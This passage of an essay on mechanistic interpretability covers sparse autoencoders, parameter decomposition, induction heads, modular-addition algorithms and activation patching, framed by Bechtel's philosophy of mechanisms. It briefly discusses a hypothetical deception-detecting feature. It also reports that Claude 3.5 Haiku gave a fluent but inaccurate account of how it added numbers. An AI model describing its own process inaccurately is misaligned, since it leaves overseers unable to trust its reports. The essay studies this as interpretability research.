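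The second term also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong a feature is. If a feature has a true strength of 1 and nothing else is active, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. Researchers call this shrinkage, and some versions avoid the penalty by keeping only the *k* strongest features.

By mid-2024 researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters, and many of those features were easy to interpret. But the features could miss information that the models used. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment in which the activations at one layer of GPT-4 were replaced with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10 percent of its training compute. Researchers have since turned to transcoders, which predict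 a layer's output from its input and so approximate both what the layer does and what its activations contain. Cross-layer transcoders use features that can write to several later layers.

### Features that split

The features in a dictionary can also change when researchers make it larger. Suppose a network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "black" as (0, 1), and nothing in the network depends on the combination. A dictionary with these two features represents a black cat, (1, 1), by using each at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A larger dictionary can include a "black cat" feature halfway between them and rebuild the same vector with that feature alone, at a strength of 1.41. This lowers the loss, so training will tend to add the feature even though the network doesn't use it.

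This problem is called feature splitting. As a dictionary grows, narrow features replace a broad one, and in the extreme case each training text could have its own feature. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders and cross-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small language model. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If the model contained a fixed stock of features and the smaller dictionary had already found most of them, many of the larger one's features should have gone unused. A follow-up comparison of the features' directions indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting features rather than discovering new ones.

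Features may also be compounds. Braun and colleagues discuss a 2024 finding that a feature for Einstein points in a similar direction to features related to Germany, physics and famous people. A researcher could count Einstein as one part or as a mixture of several. Braun and colleagues suspect that the feature points toward physics because the network applies its physics-related weights to it. If so, a list of features leaves out the computation that explains how the features are arranged.

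Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues for the conclusion that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set of units. They also report a 2026 finding that independently trained autoencoders may learn different individual features, even though the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. For example, one run might describe a plane using two directions, and another run might use two different directions in the same plane. The plane would then be a better candidate for a part than any of the four directions.

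### Taking the weights apart

Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition partly in response to these problems. Their method writes a network's weights as a sum of components. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, though most of its entries may be zero. The components must meet three criteria.

Faithfulness requires the components, *P*₁ to *P*_C, to add up to the full set of original weights, θ, so the method penalizes the squared difference between θ and *P*₁ + … + *P*_C. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because two networks with different weights can behave identically.

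Minimality means the network should need as few components as possible for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much the output for that input depends on each component. It then adds up the components with the highest estimates, runs the network with the sum as its weights, and penalizes any difference from the original output.

The simplicity criterion requires each component to contain as little machinery as possible. The method measures this by the rank of a component's matrices, which is the number of independent directions each matrix reads from and writes to. Without this criterion, the entire network could count as one component.

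The toy model of superposition has a plausible right way to choose the parts. In the example with three properties, the columns of *W* are **d**₁, **d**₂ and **d**₃, and the natural components are three copies of *W*, each with two columns set to zero. They add up to *W*, each has rank one, and when a text is only in French, the first copy produces the same output as the full matrix. Standard methods of factoring a matrix can't produce these components, because they yield at most two when there are two dimensions.

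Braun and colleagues tested their method on a model with 5 properties in 2 dimensions and one with 40 in 10. In both, each column of *W* had a counterpart in some component that pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine above .99. But this method also has a shrinkage problem, since the counterparts were 11 percent too short in the smaller model and about 6 percent too short in the larger one.

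In a second toy model, 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, one for each input, so not every function can have its own neuron. The method found a component for each function. To check them, the researchers repeatedly ablated half of all the components. The output hardly changed when they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they did not. Some components also partly carried out a second function. In a third model, which spread the neurons over two layers, the method found components that spanned both layers, but more components mixed two functions than in the second model.

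These results show that the method can find parts that no list of neurons or layers would contain. They are weaker evidence that it would find the parts of an unfamiliar network. Braun and colleagues often had to tune the settings extensively before the method reached the correct solution, and they could do so because they already knew that solution. One of these settings is the number of components to use per input, which nobody knows for a real language model. The method also needs a lot of memory, since each component takes up as much as the whole network.

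### From toy models to language models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computing resources needed by using rank-one matrices as the basic pieces and leaving the grouping to a later step. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a small trained function that predicts how important each piece *i* is for an input, as a number *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between *g*ᵢ and 1 and checks that the network's output stays the same. It also penalizes high values of *g*ᵢ, so that a piece counts as important only when the network needs it.

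The random numbers matter because they produce many combinations of ablations, and testing these exposes invented pieces that testing only the important pieces would miss. Suppose a network's weights add 6 to some quantity whenever a bracket appears. A bad decomposition might contain a "round bracket" piece that adds 6, a "square bracket" piece that also adds 6 and a leftover piece that subtracts 6. The three add up to the original weights. For a round bracket, the decomposition could list only the first piece as important, and that piece alone gives the right answer. If the other two were unimportant, removing only the leftover piece would make no difference, but it raises the total to 12.

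*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which finds directions among the weights by reconstructing gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

In April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a complete language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. This version tests random combinations of ablations and also searches for the combination that does the most damage. It divided the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces in use, an average of 205 of which mattered for any one token.

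Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use by the measure they applied in this test. The pieces did not split as transcoder features had, which is good evidence that the method does not produce finer pieces merely because it has room for them. The runs could still have found different pieces, and checking this would require matching the pieces individually across runs.

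The pieces also provide evidence about whether attention heads are parts. The two largest pieces involved in computing one layer's attention scores were active on more than 96 percent of tokens. Together they gave nearby tokens higher scores, both in the previous-token head and in other heads of the same layer. None of the pieces involved in computing these scores was confined to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this spread only weak evidence of shared computation, since their method allows a piece to cover all the heads from the start. The similar work that the two largest pieces do in several heads is stronger evidence.

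The decomposition is far from complete. With only the important pieces in place, the model predicted text about as well as the original had at 12 percent of its training compute. The search for damaging combinations gave a more worrying result. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching but 25 after 160 steps, when the predictions had become very different. The model therefore can't do without some sets of supposedly unimportant pieces. The pieces are separable under most ablations but not all, so in this sense they are not fully decomposable.

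In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called their approach "more-or-less ready" for use on models that people care about. Later results are mixed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applied parameter decomposition to two models many times larger, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. Leaving out two of the losses, including the one that requires pieces to tolerate any combination of ablations, made the pieces easier to interpret, slightly less diverse, and worse for editing the weights. The paper describes these results as noisy and says it is unclear whether fully modular components can be obtained.

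### Joints or purposes

Plato compared good classification to cutting up an animal at its joints. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop parameter decomposition, wrote with colleagues in 2025 of "carving neural networks at their joints", and Braun and colleagues use the same image. They accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but argue that it misses the joints because it is needlessly long and its units are polysemantic. On this view, feature splitting is a sign that sparse autoencoders have not found the network's real parts.

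Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single set of real parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the correct one. In a neural network, the level that matters depends on whether someone wants to control the network's output, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Feature splitting need not be a problem if a small dictionary serves one purpose and a large one serves another.

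The existence of many levels doesn't rule out joints, since there could be joints at each level. A heart divides into chambers and valves, and a chamber divides into cells. Neither division is the only correct one, but a "part" made of half a chamber and half a valve would be a mistake at either level. For a network, it matters how the rival decompositions are related. If a large dictionary divides a small one's "bracket" into "round bracket" and "square bracket", the two are consistent and the large one adds detail. If two dictionaries of the same size cut across each other, they can't both follow the joints. The instability of features across training runs suggests that some dictionaries do cut across each other, and the stability of the subspaces suggests that there may be joints at a coarser level.

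The best evidence for natural joints would be that methods with different assumptions found the same parts. Neuroscientists trust the border of area 17 because they find it in the same place whether they look at cells, connections or responses to light. An interpretability researcher could similarly check whether the directions that pieces of the weights read and write match the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model. It would also help if one set of parts worked for several purposes, including some its discoverers had not considered. There is a little evidence of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues changed which emoticons their model predicted by rewriting a single piece. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results after restricting the training to one piece whose label mentioned only German. But a useful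 edit shows only that a piece has a fairly specific effect, and pieces from a different decomposition might have worked as well.

The view that the choice of parts depends on our purposes would gain support if two decompositions described a network equally well, cut across each other, and were each better for a different job. The experiments on Gemma and Qwen come closest to showing this, because one version of the method produced parts that were easier to interpret and the other produced parts that were easier to edit. But the results are noisy, so both versions may be poor approximations of a decomposition that would be better for both jobs.

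The two sides disagree less in practice than in their slogans. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that calling their components the true mechanisms would first require accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. They suggest that researchers decide how well a decomposition must withstand damaging ablations by considering which ablations they are likely to perform, and on which inputs, so the standard depends on the researchers' purpose. Williams and colleagues don't treat every decomposition as acceptable, because a decomposition can fail the tests of prediction and intervention.

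Both can therefore accept Hu and colleagues' advice to treat the choice of part as a hypothesis and test it against neighboring levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population can do the same job without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough. To test the previous-token head in the same way, a researcher can ablate it, then restore it and ablate the pair of pieces that runs through several heads. If the layer still attends to the previous token after the first ablation but not after the second, the pair is the better part for explaining that behavior, even if the head is better for explaining something else.

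## Finding the operations

Researchers who have settled on a set of parts still need words for what each part does. Bechtel argued in 2005 that they usually borrow these words from the wrong level. Some describe the parts in the terms they already use for the whole system, which is too high a level, and others use the operations of a more basic science, which is too low. In his main example, fermentation, chemists needed more than a century to find a better vocabulary.

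### Three accounts of fermentation

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier explained this as an exchange among the elements in sugar: part of the carbon gains oxygen and becomes carbon dioxide, while the rest of the sugar loses oxygen and becomes alcohol. For glucose, in modern notation, the change is

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₆O + 2 CO₂.

The atoms balance, but this is a weak test because two molecules of lactic acid, C₃H₆O₃, contain the same atoms as one molecule of glucose. A reaction in which yeast turned glucose into lactic acid would therefore balance too. Balancing the atoms also doesn't show which compounds form in between. Bechtel calls such accounts under-constrained, because chemists had no principles for deciding which changes were possible.

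Justus Liebig's *Animal Chemistry* (1842) shows how wrong a chemist could be even with detailed formulas. Liebig proposed that animals break down protein whenever they do work. In 1866 Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus tested this on themselves by climbing the Faulhorn in the Swiss Alps and measuring their food and waste. The results did not support the idea that protein had supplied all their energy.

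After Buchner's work on yeast extract, researchers who suspected that methylglyoxal was an intermediate in fermentation asked whether it would ferment as rapidly as sugar. This was a sensible test, since yeast should be able to finish a process that is already partly done. But they used the same word, "ferment", for the step and for the whole process, so saying that sugar ferments because methylglyoxal ferments would not explain how methylglyoxal ferments.

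Organic chemists supplied the missing vocabulary when they found that compounds contain groups of atoms, such as phosphate, hydroxyl and carboxyl groups, attached to a carbon backbone. A reaction can add, remove or move a whole group. In the last two steps of alcoholic fermentation, yeast removes a carboxyl group from the compound pyruvate, releasing carbon dioxide, and then adds hydrogen to what is left, making alcohol. Neither step is itself a fermentation. The new vocabulary also ruled out some reactions, because an enzyme can remove a carboxyl group only from a compound that has one. Biochemists could also use it to describe other processes that remove carboxyl groups, such as the citric acid cycle.

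### Borrowed words for the mind

Psychologists often divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval. Bechtel thinks this division is at too high a level, because encoding, storing and retrieving are things that people do. Someone can write a note in shorthand, put it in a drawer and take it out again, but saying that the brain does the same describes remembering as if a person inside the head were doing it.

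He makes the same objection to theories in which the mind manipulates symbols. Alan Turing modeled his idealized computer on people who calculated by hand for a living. The tape replaced their paper, and the reading device replaced the person. Theorists who later used this machine as a model of the mind therefore put the person and the paper inside the head. Bechtel recounts that when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, Simon and his children acted out its operations. Newell and Simon later asked people to talk aloud while solving puzzles, and built programs from the steps those people reported.

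Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, instead based their operations on those of neurons. Each unit adds up its inputs and produces an output. Bechtel suspects that this level is too low. Neurons take part in every mental operation, as atoms take part in every chemical reaction, but he expects the operations themselves to be performed by larger parts.

### Must operations differ in kind?

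The case against looking for operations at too high a level relies on the premise that a mechanism's operations usually differ in kind from what the whole mechanism does. Bechtel allows that the mind could be an exception but says it would be a very unusual one. He points out that engineers get new results by organizing existing components. Evolution likewise produced human abilities largely by reorganizing components that other primates also have, and it would be odd if symbol-processing components had evolved in species that could not yet process symbols.

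The evolutionary argument is not decisive even for people. A child who learns to add on paper can later add in her head, using steps that resemble the written ones. The argument gives no support at all in the case of language models, since developers train them on text from the start and nothing in their history prevents them from having components that manipulate symbols. Vision is a partial exception that Bechtel himself describes. Areas of the visual cortex extract edges, color and motion, roughly as one would guess from the fact that people see them. More surprisingly, some cells respond to complex forms or circular motion.

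An operation can be of the same kind as the whole process it helps explain, as in a common method of sorting a list. To sort 7, 2, 9, 4, a program splits the list in half, sorts each half to get 2, 7 and 4, 9, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Sorting is one of the program's operations, but the explanation isn't circular, because each half is shorter than the original list and a list with one number needs no sorting.

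Each operation should demand less than the whole ability it helps explain. Retrieving the right record from a lifetime of records fails this test as a step in remembering, because finding the right record is most of what remembering involves. Words normally used for people are harmless if researchers define them as operations that pass the test. For example, interpretability researchers say that a head "attends" to a token, which sounds like something a person does, but they define the word as a simpler operation.

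### High and low in a network

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that is strong when a model is about to deceive a user, names it the deception feature, and finds that the model deceives less when she suppresses it. If she then explains that the model deceives because its deception feature is active, she repeats the mistake about methylglyoxal. Her label may be good enough for an alarm, but it doesn't explain the deception, because the pattern might represent a conflict between a statement and a stored fact, an instruction to keep a secret, or characters who lie in novels. Each possibility suggests a different mechanism and different cases in which the pattern would be absent.

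At the other extreme, she could list the network's arithmetic. For a transformer with one layer, most of the list fits on a line:

logits ≈ *W*_U *W*_out ReLU(*W*_in **x**),

where **x** is the vector after the attention step and each *W* is a matrix of weights. The formula is true, but it is equally true of a network that has memorized its training examples and of one that has learned a general rule. Filling in the numbers would distinguish the two networks without telling her what the difference is.

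| | Too high | In between | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermenting sugar | An intermediate ferments | Remove a carboxyl group | Atoms change places |
| Completing a name from the prompt | A head recalls names | Compare a token with records, copy the one that follows | Multiply matrices |
| Adding two numbers | A component adds | Rotate, look up a digit, estimate | Multiply matrices |

### Induction, one token at a time

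A network reads the letters K T R P K, one token each, and should predict T, because T followed the first K. The two heads that completed "Mirel" with "Dovash" can do this too. The earlier head records the previous token at each position. At the last position, the later head compares the current token, K, with all these records. In this invented example, a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

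| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Score | Proportion of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | T | K | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | R | T | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | P | R | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | K | P | 0 | 0.007 |

The proportion for position 2 is exp(5) / (exp(5) + 4), or 0.974. The later head then copies the identities of the tokens it attends to, in these proportions. If it adds 10 times each token's proportion to that token's logit, it raises the logit of T by 9.7 and no other logit by more than 0.2.

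*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated and raises that token's logit. An earlier head is necessary because at the start nothing at position 2 indicates that K came before T. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the task takes two layers.

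Recording the previous token, comparing and copying are each simpler than predicting the next token. The description also implies that the algorithm fails when the same token has been followed by different ones. After K T R K P K, the records at T and P both match the final K, so the later head attends equally to both and doesn't favor either as the prediction. Such cases are common in ordinary text, where "San" may precede both "Francisco" and "Diego" in one article. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies induction heads whose attention adapts to the context, which could resolve these cases. The simple algorithm is therefore only part of what induction heads do in a language model.

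Even "copying" is too coarse a label, because it covers two operations that usually give the same output. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. Models need the token-copying heads to repeat nonsense, and they use the word-copying heads to translate. When the researchers ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

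### Addition by rotation

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the hours start again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add this way with 113 in place of 12, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon memorized these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get the remaining pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

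Nanda and colleagues used the network's weights and activations to work out the method it had learned. In the network's task, 80 + 50 gives 17, because the sum is 130 and 130 minus 113 is 17.

1. The network places each number *n* on a circle, at an angle of 360° × *kn*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 14, and ignoring full turns, 80 is at 328.1° and 50 is at 70.1°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0.85, −0.53) for 80 and (0.34, 0.94) for 50.
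2. The attention heads and neurons combine these numbers according to two identities from trigonometry:

 cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
 sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The results are 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle of 17 on the circle. For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes the cosine of the difference between 38.2° and the angle of *c*. This cosine is 1 if the two angles coincide and lower otherwise. The network does the same with four other frequencies and adds up the results to get the logits.

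One circle alone would not be reliable. With *k* = 14, the numbers 17 and 25 are only about 3 degrees apart, so 25 scores almost as well as 17. The other circles separate them. The table shows this for the five frequencies this network used, weighted equally.

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
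| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The identities are visible in the network. For one output at *k* = 14, Nanda and colleagues found that the neurons together supplied about 44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β. The first identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. When the researchers replaced all the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the network's predictions for new pairs improved slightly, so whatever the sum left out was probably noise.

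*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as representing numbers as rotations and composing them using sines and cosines. This is a good level of description because the network composes the rotations by multiplying and adding coordinates, and none of those steps is a modular addition. The level would be too high if the account said only that some component "composed rotations". Rotations by multiples of 1/113 of a turn combine exactly as the numbers do modulo 113, so that account would only rename modular addition.

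### Cutting the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can do the same task by a different method. They used 59 in place of 113 and called the method above the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention makes possible. They also trained a network whose attention was fixed to give every position the same weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the point halfway between the two inputs and computed which slice of the circle that point was in.

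An ordinary clock face shows how this works, with angles measured from 12.

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Its distance from the center | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 210° and 180° | 195° | 0.97 | 30°, or 1 o'clock |
| 11 + 2 | 330° and 60° | 15° | 0.71 | 30°, or 1 o'clock |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 | 30°, or 1 o'clock |
| 7 + 1 | 210° and 30° | none | 0 | none |

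The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on one line through the center, and doubling a midpoint's angle gives the answer whichever side of the center it is on. A network can double an angle *t* without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and neurons can easily produce absolute values. The last row shows the method's weakness. Two numbers directly opposite each other on the clock have their midpoint at the center, so the method cannot distinguish 7 + 1 from 8 + 2.

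This weakness can be used to identify the method. The logit of the correct answer shouldn't depend on how far apart the two inputs are in the Clock, but in the Pizza it should shrink as their midpoint approaches the center. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network with fixed attention to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. Overall accuracy rose from 33 percent with one circle to 91 percent with three, which have different weak spots.

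Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied seem to have used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34 percent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and the rest were left largely unexplained. Researchers have since looked for a description general enough to cover the different solutions, as in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). "Combine two angles" is a true description of both the Clock and the Pizza, but we can't use it to predict which sums will be difficult for a network.

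### Two paths to 95

In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They extracted features with cross-layer transcoders and traced which ones influenced which others as the model answered 36 + 59.

They found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path is exact but computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to one for a sum ending in 5. The researchers call this a lookup table, since the model has in effect memorized the sums of single digits. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The answer is still correct if the estimate is off by several units, as long as the estimate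 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

Estimating the sum and looking up a digit are good candidates for operations, because neither is enough on its own to add two numbers. The lookup feature was also active in texts that contained no sums. In an astronomer's table, one measurement started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

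Bechtel recommended a similar strategy for the brain. When one area takes part in several tasks, researchers should look for a requirement the tasks share. Here, each task requires the model to add two numbers, and the pair of last digits is the same across tasks, which someone would not guess from reading about astronomy and polymers.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but nothing like it appeared in the traced paths. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights reduced its errors. Newell and Simon's use of spoken reports would have failed here, because the model's report was fluent and plausible but wrong about the operations. Anthropic notes that people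 don't know all the details of how their own brains work either.

The traced paths are also fallible evidence. They come from a replacement that only approximates parts of the model, and a different set of features might divide the computation differently. The change from 1995 to 1998 is better evidence because it followed from the proposed operation and could easily have failed to occur.

### What full access changes

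Biologists found many operations by following materials through a process. They could block a reaction and see which substance accumulated, or add a suspected intermediate and see whether the later steps went ahead. Bechtel explains that psychologists could not follow information this way because they could not observe the vehicles that carry it in the brain. They could use error patterns and reaction times only to reject some proposals.

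Interpretability researchers can observe every vehicle in a network. They can also insert a suspected intermediate, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped one lookup feature for another. This access is a major advantage, since it is hard to see how anyone could have found the trigonometric identities from a network's answers alone.

Access to a network's internals doesn't supply the concepts needed to explain it, however. Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but when researchers analyzed them with the frequencies that work for addition, they found nearly all the frequencies in use, and the networks' method looked much harder to interpret. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artifact of the analysis. Frequency analysis suited to multiplication shows that only a few frequencies matter and that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a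 slide rule does.

For example, with 7 in place of 113, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. In this list, 2 comes second and 6 comes third.

To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their positions in the list. The sum is 5, and the fifth number in the list is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Once the numbers are in this order, a network can multiply them by rotation. Every weight was available from the beginning, but the pattern was hard to see until someone thought of the right order. Similarly, Bechtel's chemists knew which atoms sugar contained long before they thought of chemical groups.

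### Labels and catalogues

Researchers can't examine every component of a large model by hand, so they increasingly assign labels automatically. One way is to set a threshold on a score. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models a random sequence twice and measures how much attention each head pays, on average, to the token that induction would predict. Heads that score above 0.3 count as induction heads. By this measure, ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while models with a separate component for copying had 4. The score is exact and takes little compute, but it measures only where a head attends, not whether it copies what it finds there, which the definition of an induction head also requires. A head that scores 0.31 may also mainly do something other than induction.

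In another common method, researchers give a language model the passages on which a component is most active, ask it for a short description, and check how well the description predicts the component's activity on new passages. With the lookup feature for 6 and 9, a description such as "numbers in tables and citations" would fit many of the passages but leave out the addition. Anthropic's researchers could identify the addition because they also tried all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when the feature was active. Even a correct description of when a component is active covers only its input. A description of its operation also has to cover what the component produces and how that depends on the input.

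Automatic labels are therefore more useful for choosing which parts of a network to study than for explaining what those parts do. Barez and colleagues discuss guardrails for automated interpretability and ways to combine it with human analysis. This approach is sensible as long as the humans do more than approve labels that sound plausible.

A catalogue of operations would make labeling easier, because researchers could choose from known possibilities. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call features and circuits that recur across models and tasks "motifs", and treat their universality as a hypothesis. Some evidence supports it. Induction heads appear in many transformers, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network adds with the same trigonometric identities. But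 the Pizza algorithm and the many networks without circles show that recurrence is far from guaranteed, even for one simple task.

Researchers have found only a few operations so far, namely copying, comparison, lookup and rotation, and nobody yet knows how much of a language model's work they cover. Researchers also lack a way to tell which operations are possible, the kind of guide that made molecular groups so useful to biochemists. A network's design may provide part of that guide. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to the normal amount, and found that networks with circles switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. The operations a network learned thus depended on which ones its design made easy, so researchers could begin a catalogue by working out what each kind of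 component can do easily.

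## Matching operations to parts and testing the match

After identifying candidate parts and operations, a researcher still has to match them. Each match is a hypothesis, and activity in the part at the right moment is only weak evidence for it. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a stricter test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part belongs to the mechanism of a phenomenon if researchers can change the phenomenon by changing what the part does, and vice versa.

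The first half of the test rules out activity that only accompanies the phenomenon. For example, Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorize the object. The second half rules out background conditions. Stopping a woman's heart would stop her from remembering what she ate at a wedding, but her heart beats in much the same way whether or not she tries to remember.

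Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can change a phenomenon without directly changing some of its parts, because the phenomenon consists of what the parts do. In practice, researchers change the task or the input and observe the part. In a language model, a part can easily pass this second half of the test by accident, because a new prompt changes nearly every activation. The control prompt should therefore differ from the original only in the respect that matters to the phenomenon.

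### Lesions, stimulation and recording

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers test localizations in similar ways.

| | In a brain | In a network | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the part | Lesion or silencing | Ablation | The phenomenon depends on the part |
| Change its state | Electrical stimulation | Steering (adding a chosen pattern to the activations) or patching | The part's state affects the phenomenon |
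| Change the task and observe | Recording | Reading activations on contrasting prompts | The part's state varies with the phenomenon |

Removing a part can have misleading side effects. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate effect to the disruption of downstream circuits. Setting an attention head's output to zero can cause a similar problem, because later components may rely on its average output even when that average carries no information about the task.

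Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of control prompts. Ablating a head whose output is the same on every prompt then changes nothing, so the test excludes it, just as Craver's test excludes the heart. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, instead uses the head's output on one control prompt.

### Measuring the effect of a patch

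In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Their score *D* was the logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the giver's.

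In one experiment, they replaced the outputs of four heads in the middle layers with the outputs of the same heads on an altered sentence. We can express the effect of such a patch as a proportion:

*E* = (*D*_original − *D*_patched) / (*D*_original − *D*_altered).

*E* is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model answers as it would have answered the altered sentence.

The average *D* for the original sentences was 3.55. If the altered sentence has Mary giving the drink, the names exchange roles, so *D*_altered should be about −3.55. Patching the four heads from such sentences lowered *D* to −3.16, which gives

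*E* = (3.55 + 3.16) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.95.

These four heads therefore carry nearly all the information the model uses to choose between the names. Wang and colleagues separated the signal for which name occurs twice from the signal for where it first occurred by altering the sentence in other ways. Throughout the table, 1 means a complete reversal of the answer.

| Sentence that supplied the four heads' outputs | Signal changed | *D* | *E* |
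|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | None | 3.55 | 0 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Position | −0.99 | 0.64 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | Name | 1.77 | 0.25 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Both | −3.16 | 0.95 |

The position matters more than the name, and the two effects nearly add up to the joint effect. An ablation could not have shown this, because it would have removed both signals at once.

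Researchers can also run the model on the altered sentence and patch in activations from the original to see how much of the original answer returns. Restoring activations this way can give the opposite result from disrupting them. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, disrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back completely. If both heads are necessary, disrupting one is enough to lose the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring any of it back.

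### The indirect-object circuit

Patching a head's output affects everything that comes after it, so Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which heads act directly on which others. They changed what one head sent to a chosen receiver while holding the heads in between at their original values. They started from the heads that directly affect the logits and worked backward, finding 26 heads in seven groups.

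| Group | Heads | Proposed operation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use the previous-token heads' records to supply similar information about the position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
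| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over much of the copying when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. These are the four heads in the patching experiment.

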